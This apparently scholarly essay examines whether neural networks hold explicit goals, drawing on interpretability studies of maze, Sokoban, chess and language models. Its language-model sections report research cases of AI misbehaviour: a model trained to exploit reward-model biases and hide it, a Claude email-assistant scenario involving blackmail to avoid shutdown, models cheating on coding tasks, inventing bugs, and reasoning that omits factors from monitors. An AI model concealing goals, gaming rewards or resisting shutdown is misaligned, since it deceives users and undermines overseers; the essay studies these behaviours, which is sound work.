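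The Sokoban network plans, but it is less clear that it contains an explicitly represented objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires. In PlaNet, the reward model can score any predicted state, whether or not PlaNet plans to go there. In the Sokoban network, a high activation means both that a move looks good and that the network plans to make it, so nobody could replace the scores without changing the candidate plans. Its goal is therefore much less separable from its plans than PlaNet's is. The network counts as a mesa-optimizer only if a score can be explicit while also being part of the plan. That isn't an unreasonable reading, but the definition leaves the question open.

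Knowing how the network plans also lets researchers improve its planning without giving it a new goal. The network had trained on levels of 10 × 10 squares and failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, because the activations faded along long paths. When the 2025 team multiplied the weights of the relevant kernels by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. It still pushed boxes onto targets, but could now do so over longer distances.

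At first sight, part of this machinery also seems to appear suddenly. Let *s* be the average weight with which the channels for one direction strengthen themselves, and *c* the average weight between channels for different directions, which is negative if they suppress each other. To measure how far the network had developed its competition between paths, the 2025 team used

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

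This measure rose sharply from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps of training, out of 2 billion. But the formula gives +1 whenever *s* is positive and *c* is negative, however small they are. If *s* goes from −0.01 to 0.01 while *c* goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the measure jumps from −1 to +1, although each weight has changed by only 0.02. The measure is still +1 at the end of training, when *s* is about 0.5 and *c* is about −0.2. So the competition may well have grown gradually from almost nothing, and the sudden jump doesn't show that the network crossed a sharp line between having no objective and having one.

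### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test than Sokoban because the opponent's replies matter too. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, looks a few moves ahead within its own computation. The network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations might do the same. Taufeeque and colleagues observe, however, that work of this kind identifies particular mechanisms without explaining the whole algorithm.

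Finding a later move in a network's activations is also little evidence of what the network's goal is. Suppose a network represents a knight sacrifice now and the checkmate that follows two moves later. It might choose the sacrifice because it scores positions and gives checkmate the highest score. Or it might not score positions at all, and instead have learned that strong players in positions like this sacrifice the knight and then mate. In both cases, researchers could find the later move in the activations, and changing that representation might change the first move.

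Editing the goal would be more informative. Researchers could look for activations that distinguish winning from losing, reverse them, and see whether the network started playing skilfully to lose. If it did, its goal would be highly editable. If it just played badly, the edit might have damaged its knowledge of chess, or the network might have no separate representation of the goal to reverse.

### Probes for goal-directedness itself

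Xu and Rivera, in *Towards measuring goal-directedness in AI systems* (2024), tried to detect goal-directedness without first finding a particular plan or goal. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they trained classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned from either sparse or dense training signals. In a maze, a sparse signal might indicate only whether the network has reached the exit, while a dense one might also indicate after each step whether it is getting closer. Xu and Rivera took sparseness to correspond to goal-directedness.

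A classifier trained in this way could succeed without detecting goal-directedness. Networks that learn from sparse signals might explore more, learn more slowly or end up with larger activations, and any of these could be enough to tell the two groups apart. To rule this out, researchers could test the classifier on networks whose goal-directedness doesn't match what their training signal would predict. For example, they could train a network with a sparse signal on one maze until it had memorised a single route. If the classifier labelled this network as goal-directed, it would probably be detecting how the network had learned.

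Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the same goal can have radically different mechanisms in different systems, and even within one system, so a probe that works on one network may fail on another. The maze network gives some support for this, because it apparently tracks the cheese through more circuits than the eleven channels. The Sokoban studies are evidence against it, since five separately trained networks developed similar mechanisms. But all five had the same architecture and task, so it is unclear how far the similarity would extend to other networks.

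Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal needn't be wholly inside the agent. A mouse that searches for cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow. The maze network might be in the same position. Channel 55 tracked the cheese in every maze where cheese was the only yellow object, but it would have behaved the same way in those mazes if it tracked the colour. Calling it a cheese channel could therefore be a mistake, because it might also respond to other yellow objects, such as a lemon.

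### Which view the networks fit

The uncertainty about these networks comes partly from ignorance of how they work. The later Sokoban study, for example, found a competition between plans that the earlier one had missed. Someone who thinks the boundary is sharp could say that ignorance explains all of the uncertainty, but even when we can see the mechanism, it is unclear whether a score that also serves as a plan is an explicit objective. More experiments on the same network may not help, because we have not decided what "explicitly represented" means.

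Someone who attributes goals from behaviour can usually predict what the maze network will do by expecting it to seek the cheese or the corner. She does less well with the Sokoban network's apparent goal of saving steps, which describes its behaviour accurately in normal levels but not when researchers give a long path a head start. She can revise her description to fit the new result, but the researchers thought of the test only because they had looked at the mechanism.

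The idea that explicitness comes in degrees fits better, but it is hard to rank these two networks on a single scale. In the maze network, changing one number can often move the target, yet Mini and colleagues' results show no sign of a plan for reaching it. The Sokoban network has detailed plans that researchers can read and change, but the instruction to push boxes onto targets seems to be built into the kernels that make the plans. The maze network's target is easier to edit, while the Sokoban network probably does more to combine its goal with facts about walls and boxes. One would expect this mixed result if explicitness has several dimensions. The comparison is rough, though, because no one has run the same tests on both networks.

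## Whether stated, internal and enacted goals agree in language models

Unlike the maze and Sokoban networks, language models can state their goals, so researchers can compare the goal a model states with what its activations contain and with what it does. Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to book the cheapest flight to Oslo. The agent finds one for £95 but books another for £140, explaining that the more expensive flight leaves at a better time. That explanation may be correct, or the agent may tend to choose that airline.

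### Four places where a goal can be

A language model can have a goal in its *instructions*, the part of its input that specifies what it should do. The Oslo agent's instructions are to find the cheapest flight. A goal can also be in the model's *written reasoning* (or chain of thought), text that many models generate before they answer and use as input as they continue. The agent might write there that nobody likes getting up at four, which implies a goal of avoiding early flights. Its *activations* might represent an aim that appears in neither text, such as flying with a particular airline. Or the agent might have only a *trained tendency* to pick that airline, perhaps because people who rated its bookings during training liked the seats. Its weights would then produce that choice without anything in the model representing the airline as an aim.

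A goal that a language model states may have little effect on what it does. One model that Everitt and colleagues tested wrote that it should measure its blocks several times, then carried on without doing so.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning explicit if the plan is in the model's output and implicit if it is in the hidden activations. The distinction between explicit and implicit goals is different, because a goal in the activations is explicit if the model uses it as a goal, while a goal in the written reasoning may have no effect on what the model does.

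### Describing a trained tendency

A model may be able to report a goal that is only a trained tendency. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models could describe tendencies they had learned from examples, although nobody had trained them to do so. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reused three of these experiments to find out how little training this ability requires.

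They trained Gemma-2-9B to prefer gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward, to a smaller, certain reward, then asked it questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They trained Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write insecure code and asked it how secure its code was. They trained Gemma-2-27B to play a game in which it had to get the other player to say "ring" or "spring" without saying the word itself, and asked it which word it wanted to hear. In each case they trained an adapter, a set of extra weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. The table gives the share of answers that described the tendency correctly.

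| Trained tendency | Tiny adapter in one layer | Larger adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Take risks | 100% | 100% |
| Write insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Get the user to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Get the user to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

These experiments come close to testing reportability, since nobody told the models what their new tendencies were, and the models did fairly well. Their answers were least reliable for the game, which is the most goal-like of the tasks because the model has to bring about a particular result over several turns. But some of the questions about the game were also harder, such as naming a film with the secret word in its title.

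Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector added to the activations in one layer. With the best such vectors, the models described their tendencies about as often as before. This suggests that a model could describe itself correctly without consulting anything about its own tendencies. A vector that pushes the model towards everything to do with risk will make it pick the gamble, and will also make it answer "risk" when offered the two words. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and a vector from one task produced correct descriptions in the other only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. So the training doesn't seem to have switched on a general ability to describe oneself.

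Other evidence is harder to explain this way. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models can learn to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and that they do this better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. These models apparently have information about themselves that the other models lack. But this information needn't be a stored description of a tendency. A model might simulate the situation and use the result as its prediction, much as a person asked what she would order in a restaurant can imagine the menu and notice what she picks.

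### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually look for inconsistencies because that process is hard to read. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. A hint in the prompt may also change a model's answer, and the model may then argue for the new one. The paper found that models trained to reason at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

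A more direct test is to interfere with the reasoning itself. In an experiment on Claude models described in *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, it was probably not relying on that step. Faithfulness varied with both the model and the task. Another experiment found that three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. However, it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

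*Lie to Me* also mentions work that separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, because a model's reasoning can look faithful and still omit a key factor. The Oslo agent might have compared the departure times, as it wrote, but left out that it also favoured the airline. Checking whether each sentence was true would not reveal this omission.

Maar and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from cases in which a model argues for a wrong answer that the prompt suggested. They reason that the model must have represented the answer internally before it wrote the argument. If so, its activations encoded a goal of reaching that answer, and the written reasoning served this goal without stating it. That is plausible, but the suggestion might instead have biased each step slightly towards the answer, without the model ever having the goal of reaching it.

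### A goal square that is easier to read than to change

If a model's instructions contain a goal, one would expect its activations to represent that goal too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested this in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that picked up useless keys. The prompt showed the whole maze as text. The researchers trained a probe to identify what was in each square from activations in the middle of the network, recorded before the model started its written reasoning. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It recognised the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the maze, but often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too.

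On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the blurred map the probe decoded. This suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate picture of the maze. But overall, its moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one, so the probe must have missed some of the information the agent had.

The written reasoning changed what the activations contained. Afterwards, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while the accuracy of decoding the agent's next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. Presumably the agent had already used the map to choose a move and mainly needed to retain that choice.

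In preliminary experiments, the researchers also tried to redirect the agent. They ran the model on a maze with the goal square or the agent in a different place and copied activations from that run into the original one. Copying a single layer at the tokens where the probe had read the map, including the goal's position, didn't change the agent's choices. They changed only when the researchers copied every layer at once, either at the tokens that spelled out the maze or at the token just before the move. That result isn't very informative, because replacing everything the model has computed from the text of a maze is almost the same as giving it another maze.

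### Planned rhymes

The goal square was in the prompt, but a model writing a couplet has to choose its own rhyme. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

Maar and colleagues describe how researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations at the end of the first line already contained a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed it, the model ended the second line with other rhymes much more often and changed the earlier words to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a component for "green", the model ended the line with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The Sokoban network often resisted edits to its plan that would have made the level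 impossible to finish, but Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the edited plan even though the plan was supposed to produce a rhyme.

Maar and colleagues object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, they took its average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "night" and subtracted its average for lines that rhyme with "king". They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token. Given a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the models produced the new rhyme with steering about as often as they rhymed without it.

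They also checked whether the words in the middle of the second line prepare for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance.

Their steering often worked best on the last word of the first line. This could also happen if a model had no plan and just looked back at that word when it needed a rhyme, since changing the word's activations would then change the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore also tested the line break that follows the word. In the largest Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme,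 in 63 per cent of attempts at the most effective layer. The effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B was close to zero at every layer. The exact figure for Gemma is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Most of the effect in Gemma ran through five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a model as planning only if one representation helps cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as representing "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a". With couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

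Maar and colleagues nevertheless call implicit planning universal. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what counts as a plan. A model that has "night" in its activations at the line break, and picks its words accordingly, has a target, while one that looks back at "fright" only when it reaches the last word just has a constraint to satisfy. If a model selects "night" three words before the end, it isn't obvious which of these cases it resembles more.

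### Representations that a model can put into words

A model might use a representation without being able to report it. In 2026, Anthropic researchers looked for the representations that Claude models are ready to put into words, and described them in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked how a small change to the activations in a given layer would change the network's final activations, from which it computes a score for every possible next word. They averaged the answer over later positions and a thousand texts:

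J = average of ∂(final activations, now or later) / ∂(activations in this layer)

The matrix J maps activations in a middle layer to the words they make the model more likely to say. It is averaged over many texts to identify patterns that reflect a general readiness to say a word such as "seven", rather than patterns that favour the word only because of an unusual sum in one text. The patterns J identifies account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

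The researchers then swapped one such pattern for another, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to think of a sport and found "soccer" in its activations. When they replaced it with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the model represented "spider" before answering "8". When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered "6". Swaps like this worked in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

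The researchers could change the model's plans in the same way. The model followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. In another case, the model chose between A and B after reading whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. Its activations represented "repeat" or "switch" accordingly, and exchanging the two reversed its choice. In these cases, what the model was ready to report also guided its behavior.

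In others it didn't. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers got much the same result with eight passages.

Another test used line length, which is closer to a goal. The model read a passage broken into lines of similar length and had to continue it. It broke its own lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared among the words it was ready to output. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46". The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. This changed the model's answer to "65", but it didn't move the line breaks when the model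 continued the passage. They repeated this with eleven passages.

The model can therefore output the line length that its line breaks follow, but changing the number behind that answer changes only the answer, not the line breaks. An engineer who wanted longer lines and tested the edit by asking the model about them would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

Removing the verbalizable patterns altogether made the model much worse at mathematical word problems when it had to answer at once, but the loss was much smaller when it could write out the steps. The researchers think the model writes down what it would otherwise have to keep in its activations. Written reasoning can thus help the model solve a problem and still leave out the goal that led it to a particular answer.

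### Whether verbalizability is all-or-nothing

Most of the evidence suggests that a representation can be more or less verbalizable. In one test, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. In 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the answer that fit the new concept. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept had been only weakly present, as numbers often were.

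Instructions also had graded effects. When researchers told a model to think about citrus fruit while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in its activations. When they told models to ignore a concept, it appeared less often, but still more often than if nobody had mentioned it. The verbalizable part is defined as holding no more than about 25 patterns at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

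They did find one sharp transition. They replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' names, and varied the proportions from all of one to all of the other. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly at some point in between. So the model represents almost entirely one concept or the other, but that concept can still be strongly or weakly present.

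### A hidden objective

To test auditing methods, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal. They trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to conceal this in its answers. The model's instructions don't mention the biases or tell it to exploit them.

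*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test of this model on prompts that touched on one of the biases, prompts that asked the model about itself, and unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" At the start of its answers to all three kinds, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the 25 words the model was most ready to say. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older method for reading activations found neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

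The researchers knew the objective, so they knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen "reward" and "bias" among words like "assistant", "chat" and "prompt". The list also doesn't show how the words are related. A model with the goal of exploiting biases and one with the goal of reporting them might produce the same list. The test only read the activations, so it doesn't show whether the model would have stopped adding chocolate if someone had removed the two words from them.

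In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down. While it was reading, its activations represented "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The model evidently represented blackmail as an option but did not adopt it as a goal. Its activations also represented the situation as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed such representations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

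### Where reportability and editability part

The five dimensions make it easier to compare these cases, although many of the entries are rough judgements and some tests are missing.

| Dimension | Risk-taking in Gemma-2-9B | Planned rhyme in Gemma-3-27B | Goal square in GPT-OSS-20B | Line length in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | High: a tiny adapter in one layer adds it | Middle: five attention heads carry most of it | Probably low: spread over many layers | Unknown |
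| Editability | Probably high: a tiny adapter is enough | Middle: 63% of attempts at the best layer | Low in the activations, high in the prompt | Low, if one edits the number that it reports |
| Combinability | Unknown | Middle: earlier words tend to suit the rhyme | Middle: it plans around walls, but useless keys attract it | Unknown |
| Scope | Unknown beyond gambles | Low: one line of verse | High: nearly every move | Low: only the line breaks |
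| Reportability | High: it describes the tendency when asked | Untested | Probably high, as the prompt contains the goal | High: it states the length when asked |

In the risk-taking model, reportability and editability go together, because the same small change affects both the model's behavior and its descriptions of itself. They differ in the line-breaking model, which seems to use one representation to report the line length and another to determine where to end the line. The hidden objective is hard to classify. The model was trained to conceal it, which should make its reportability low in practice even though the relevant words are present in the model's activations, and nobody in this test tried to edit the objective.

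The Anthropic researchers also tried to change what a model does by changing only what it would say. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, some of which involved a temptation to cheat, and asked what principles it should be considering. They trained it to answer with thoughtful reflections about honesty, but not on how to finish the tasks. Then they tested it without interruptions. One test used 27 cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. On a scale from 0 for admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a secret instruction to deceive the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

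After training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared more often in the model's activations during the tasks. Removing these words raised the first score from 0.07 to 0.22, undoing most of the improvement, and raised the second from 0.05 to 0.23. Part of the second increase probably had nothing to do with the training, because the same removal raised the original model's score by 0.10. This is some evidence that the dimensions can increase together, since practice in stating a principle seems to have produced a representation that guides behaviour and that researchers can remove. But the training concerned broad principles, and similar training might not work for a habit like breaking lines, which doesn't depend on what the model is ready to say.

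### Whether the goals belong to the model or to a character

Language models learn from stories as well as from instructions, so a model that continues Lady Macbeth's speeches needs some representation of her ambition. Nobody would take that as evidence that the model has the ambition itself. Someone might object that the same is true of every goal represented in a language model's activations, because the helpful assistant is also a character and its goals aren't the model's own either.

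*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* cites earlier work that supports this. In that work, models used much the same machinery to represent the assistant as to represent fictional characters, and the same internal patterns for an emotion whether it belonged to the assistant, the user or someone else. Bozoukov and colleagues likewise suspect that their models adopted a different "persona" for each task instead of becoming generally self-aware.

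But the assistant isn't quite like the other characters a model plays. In one comparison, a user mentioned having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. Claude's activations represented "unsafe" and "dangerous" while it was still reading the message. At that point, an earlier version that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant represented only things like "pain" and "now". When Claude had to play a demon or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in its activations as its reply began, but they didn't when it played its usual part.

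The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between things like animal welfare and cheap food, and then forced its answer to begin with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its activations, but in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for that option. Its usual preferences were still present in its activations, even though its text contradicted them.

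None of this proves that the goals belong to the network rather than to a character it usually plays. That distinction may not matter much for whether the goals are explicit. An agent that plays a travel assistant really spends the user's £140, unlike an actor playing a thief, who gives the wallet back after the show. If a representation of the assistant's goal guides which flight the agent books, the system represents the goal and uses it to choose what to do, whether we attribute the goal to the network or the character.

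The objection implies that a character's goal should govern the model's behaviour only while the model is playing that character. The researchers examined another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they made its answers to ordinary programming requests begin with "I", its activations represented words such as "secretly" and "trick". The signal was weaker over the first twenty words of answers the model wrote freely, and it was absent on requests unrelated to programming. One could test how far a goal reaches by giving the model the same task in three roles, as itself, a pirate and a strict auditor, and checking whether it cheats in all three.

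## What depends on where the line is drawn

People who work on AI alignment use the distinction between explicit and implicit goals for at least three purposes: finding an AI's goal by looking inside it, predicting what the AI will do in new situations, and deciding how much precaution it calls for. If any of these needed a sharp line, the lack of one would be a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

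### Three levels of worry

Participants in the 2019 discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argued at length about what depends on where the line is drawn. Barnett thought that the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) excluded people and some dangerous networks. He preferred to worry about "malign generalization", whose description doesn't mention goals or search. It happens when a system trained for one objective does something so bad in use that people would rather it had failed completely.

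Rohin Shah, another participant, separated three levels of worry. A delivery robot can illustrate them:

- The system generalizes in some harmful way. The robot has never met ice, so it drives onto a frozen canal and sinks with the parcels.
- The system generalizes harmfully in a way that makes it sensible to say it has a goal, though the wrong one. All the houses in training had red doors, and the robot now takes everyone's medicine to red doors, finding a way round any obstacle.
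- The system contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. The robot has a map and a score for red doors, and it compares routes.

Shah wanted people to test their proposed solutions against any system with the wrong goal, whether or not it searches. Ideally the solutions would work against every harmful generalization, but he expected that most solutions would not.

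Vlad Mikulik, who worked on the 2019 paper, largely agreed. In *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he says he is happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wants to keep the claim that their goals, whatever goals turn out to be, generally differ from the reward that trained them. That claim only requires distinguishing a system's goal from the criterion that selected it, which even the intentional stance allows. For example, an observer can say that the robot is seeking red doors even though its engineers rewarded correct deliveries. This seems right, and it means that a system can have the wrong goal whether that goal counts as explicit or implicit, wherever the line is drawn.

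Barnett and Mikulik disagreed about how much theory to keep. Barnett thought that people who don't understand a phenomenon should describe it without theory, because a wrong theory suggests the wrong remedies. Mikulik found this too limiting because he expected solutions to come from an opinionated view of how agents are structured. Both could be right. It is easy to describe the danger without explaining how the robot works, but hard to see how anyone could repair the robot without such an explanation.

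### Finding a goal by inspection

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI, said on AXRP (2025) that he works on using interpretability to detect "what a neural network wants". Barnett had warned in 2019 that a network might have no clean internal objective, which would make a technique for extracting one much harder to apply. He predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. Another participant was more hopeful, suspecting that every model he was most worried about would search internally at least as much as people do, and that this might let researchers separate the model into parts.

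An inspector doesn't need a sharp line between explicit and implicit goals, but she does need to know how often her tool would find a goal that was there. Suppose 20 out of 100 networks have a harmful goal, and the tool finds nine out of ten of the goals it can read and never raises a false alarm. If it can read all the harmful goals, it finds 18, and 2 of the 82 networks that pass are harmful, about 2 per cent. If it can read only half of them, it finds 9, and 11 of the 91 networks that pass are harmful, about 12 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the share of harmful goals that are well beyond what the tool can read, and only slightly on exactly where "readable" ends.

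A tool may also recover part of a goal. For example, one found the words "reward" and "bias" in the model with the hidden objective, but not how they were related. This is still useful because it helps an auditor decide where to look next.

A goal in a separate slot would be easier to inspect but perhaps also easier to corrupt, so it may not be better for safety. Carlsmith argues that if an AI has a goal slot, which he calls *clean* goal-directedness, training could change the slot's content and the whole goal-pursuing engine would immediately work towards something else. In a tangled or *messy* AI, a small adjustment might not do that. Turning a well-behaved messy model into a *schemer*, which behaves well in training as part of a plan to get power later, might require changes to its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention.

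### Predicting an AI in new situations

Knowing an AI's explicit goal would be most useful for predicting mistakes it hasn't made yet. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* points out that a system might learn one bad habit because it resembles something that worked in training. But one such habit gives us little reason to expect another that serves the same wrong goal, unless the system has compressed its strategies around an objective it represents.

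Suppose the agent that books flights to Oslo makes ten unexplained choices between two airlines, each in a different situation. If the choices came from ten unrelated habits, each equally likely to favour either airline, the probability that all ten would favour the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. We would expect this pattern if the agent had the goal of using that airline. But training could also have produced ten habits that favour the airline, without any goal that unites them, if the people who rated the agent's bookings liked its seats. Consistent choices are therefore evidence of a common cause, which may lie in the training rather than in the agent.

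*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* also questions whether the line belongs at search, and describes a continuum from brute-force search to lookup tables. A farmer with 40 metres of fence who wants the largest rectangular pen could find it by several of these methods. If the pen is *w* metres wide, it is 20 − *w* metres long, and its area is *w*(20 − *w*).

- With brute force, he calculates the area for every width, centimetre by centimetre.
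- With a heuristic search, he tries a few widths and then looks more closely around the best.
- With binary search, he checks whether the area is still growing at some width, and halves the range of possible widths each time.
- With calculus, he sets the slope, 20 − 2*w*, to zero and gets *w* = 10 at once.
- With a lookup table, he finds the row for 40 metres and reads off 10.

Suppose a farmer with 60 metres of fence wants the rectangular pen with the largest area. Calculus gives him a width of 15 metres, but a table of answers is useless to him unless someone has added a row for 60 metres. The farmer who uses calculus combines his goal with a fact about his fence, without comparing any pens. A network that worked this way could have an explicit goal without searching. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* proposes to count everything on the continuum that effectively steers towards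 an objective, since two equally effective systems are equally worrying. It allows that a definition based on explicit representation of values may be more useful in practice, because researchers might be able to build a theory on it.

An AI that relies on heuristics can be predictable too, but only within the range of situations that shaped them. Carlsmith describes a trader who has absorbed good rules of thumb for the bond market. She will often do better there than someone who reasons about every trade, but her rules would work badly if she traded cryptocurrency. Pressure to be fast and efficient in a narrow range of environments favours such rules, whereas having to cope with many environments favours explicit reasoning. So someone who wants to predict an AI's behaviour should ask how varied its training was, even if she can't tell how explicit its goal is.

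Describing a system as if it had one explicit goal can also mislead. Barnett imagines evolution trying to keep people aligned with genetic fitness. If evolution modelled people as maximizing some utility function, the model would be useful up to a point but would lead to predictable errors, because it would leave out how people make decisions.

### From behaviour to a stored goal

If goal-directed behaviour reliably came with a represented goal, inspectors and forecasters would have much less to worry about. Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* divides this hope into a hierarchy of conjectures. Xu distinguishes a behavioural and a mechanistic sense of many words. For example, people are behaviourally honest if they tend to tell the truth, and mechanistically honest if they value telling it. His main conjecture is that a behaviourally goal-directed agent will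 also be mechanistically goal-directed if, among other assumptions, its goal is complicated enough and its environment is diverse enough.

The table sets out the more specific conjectures, with a rough judgement of how well the arguments support each.

| If an agent … | then it will … | Support |
|---|---|---|
| tends to achieve its goal | optimize explicitly | Fairly good in varied environments, weak in narrow ones |
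| achieves it efficiently | apply a lot of optimization power | Weak, because heuristics can store the results of earlier optimization |
| achieves it reliably | have a robust mechanism for optimizing | Unclear until someone says what "robust" means |
| appears to have one of a few likely goals | represent that goal explicitly | Mixed |
| has a goal that generalizes as people want | formulate it in high-level concepts | Unclear, since nobody has defined the level of a concept |
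| has a large-scale, long-term goal | have a simple goal | Little argument either way |

An argument in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* supports the step from achieving a goal to optimizing for it. If most situations are new to the system, training can't prepare a policy for each, but a system that searches can adjust as soon as it sees the situation it is in. Suppose training has 1,000 units of effort to spend on mazes that each need a different route. With ten mazes, each gets 100 units. With 10,000 mazes, each gets 0.1. Now suppose that it costs 500 units to produce a network that can search, and that such a network contributes 5 units of its own effort to every maze it meets. The totals for each maze are then:

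- 10 mazes: 500/10 + 5 = 55, which is worse than 100
- 10,000 mazes: 500/10,000 + 5 = 5.05, which is much better than 0.1

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a varied environment favours search and a narrow one may not. They don't determine whether the network would compare options or find an answer more directly, as the farmer can with calculus.

The chess network that learned from Stockfish is evidence against the conjecture about efficiency, unless the network looks ahead internally. Training seems to have stored a great deal of earlier search in its weights, and Xu himself asks how much of this "cached optimization" heuristics can hold.

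The most important inference for an inspector is that a system that appears to have a goal also represents it. Xu asks whether simple goals are more likely to be represented explicitly, and whether they are also easier to approximate with heuristics. If both are true, a goal's simplicity is poor evidence of how a system stores it. The Sokoban network's apparent goal of saving steps is simple but almost certainly implicit. The inference looks safer for complicated goals. A commenter on *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* thought that a system would need to represent a sufficiently complex goal, or at least understand it, to pursue it with very high competence. That is plausible, since it is hard to imagine a collection of habits that would run a hospital well in all circumstances. But nobody has said how complex a goal must be, so the argument doesn't show where to draw the line.

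### Three prisoners

A commenter in the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* used a story about three prisoners to argue that how much precaution an AI calls for does not depend on how much of its behaviour an explicit goal controls.

Alice is obsessed with breaking out. She eats, works and makes friends only as far as it helps her escape. Escape isn't an explicit goal for Carol, although she would certainly walk out if she came across an open door. She reads, works and talks to people. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends a total of half an hour watching the guards and exploring the building, and another half hour before sleep thinking hard about how to get out.

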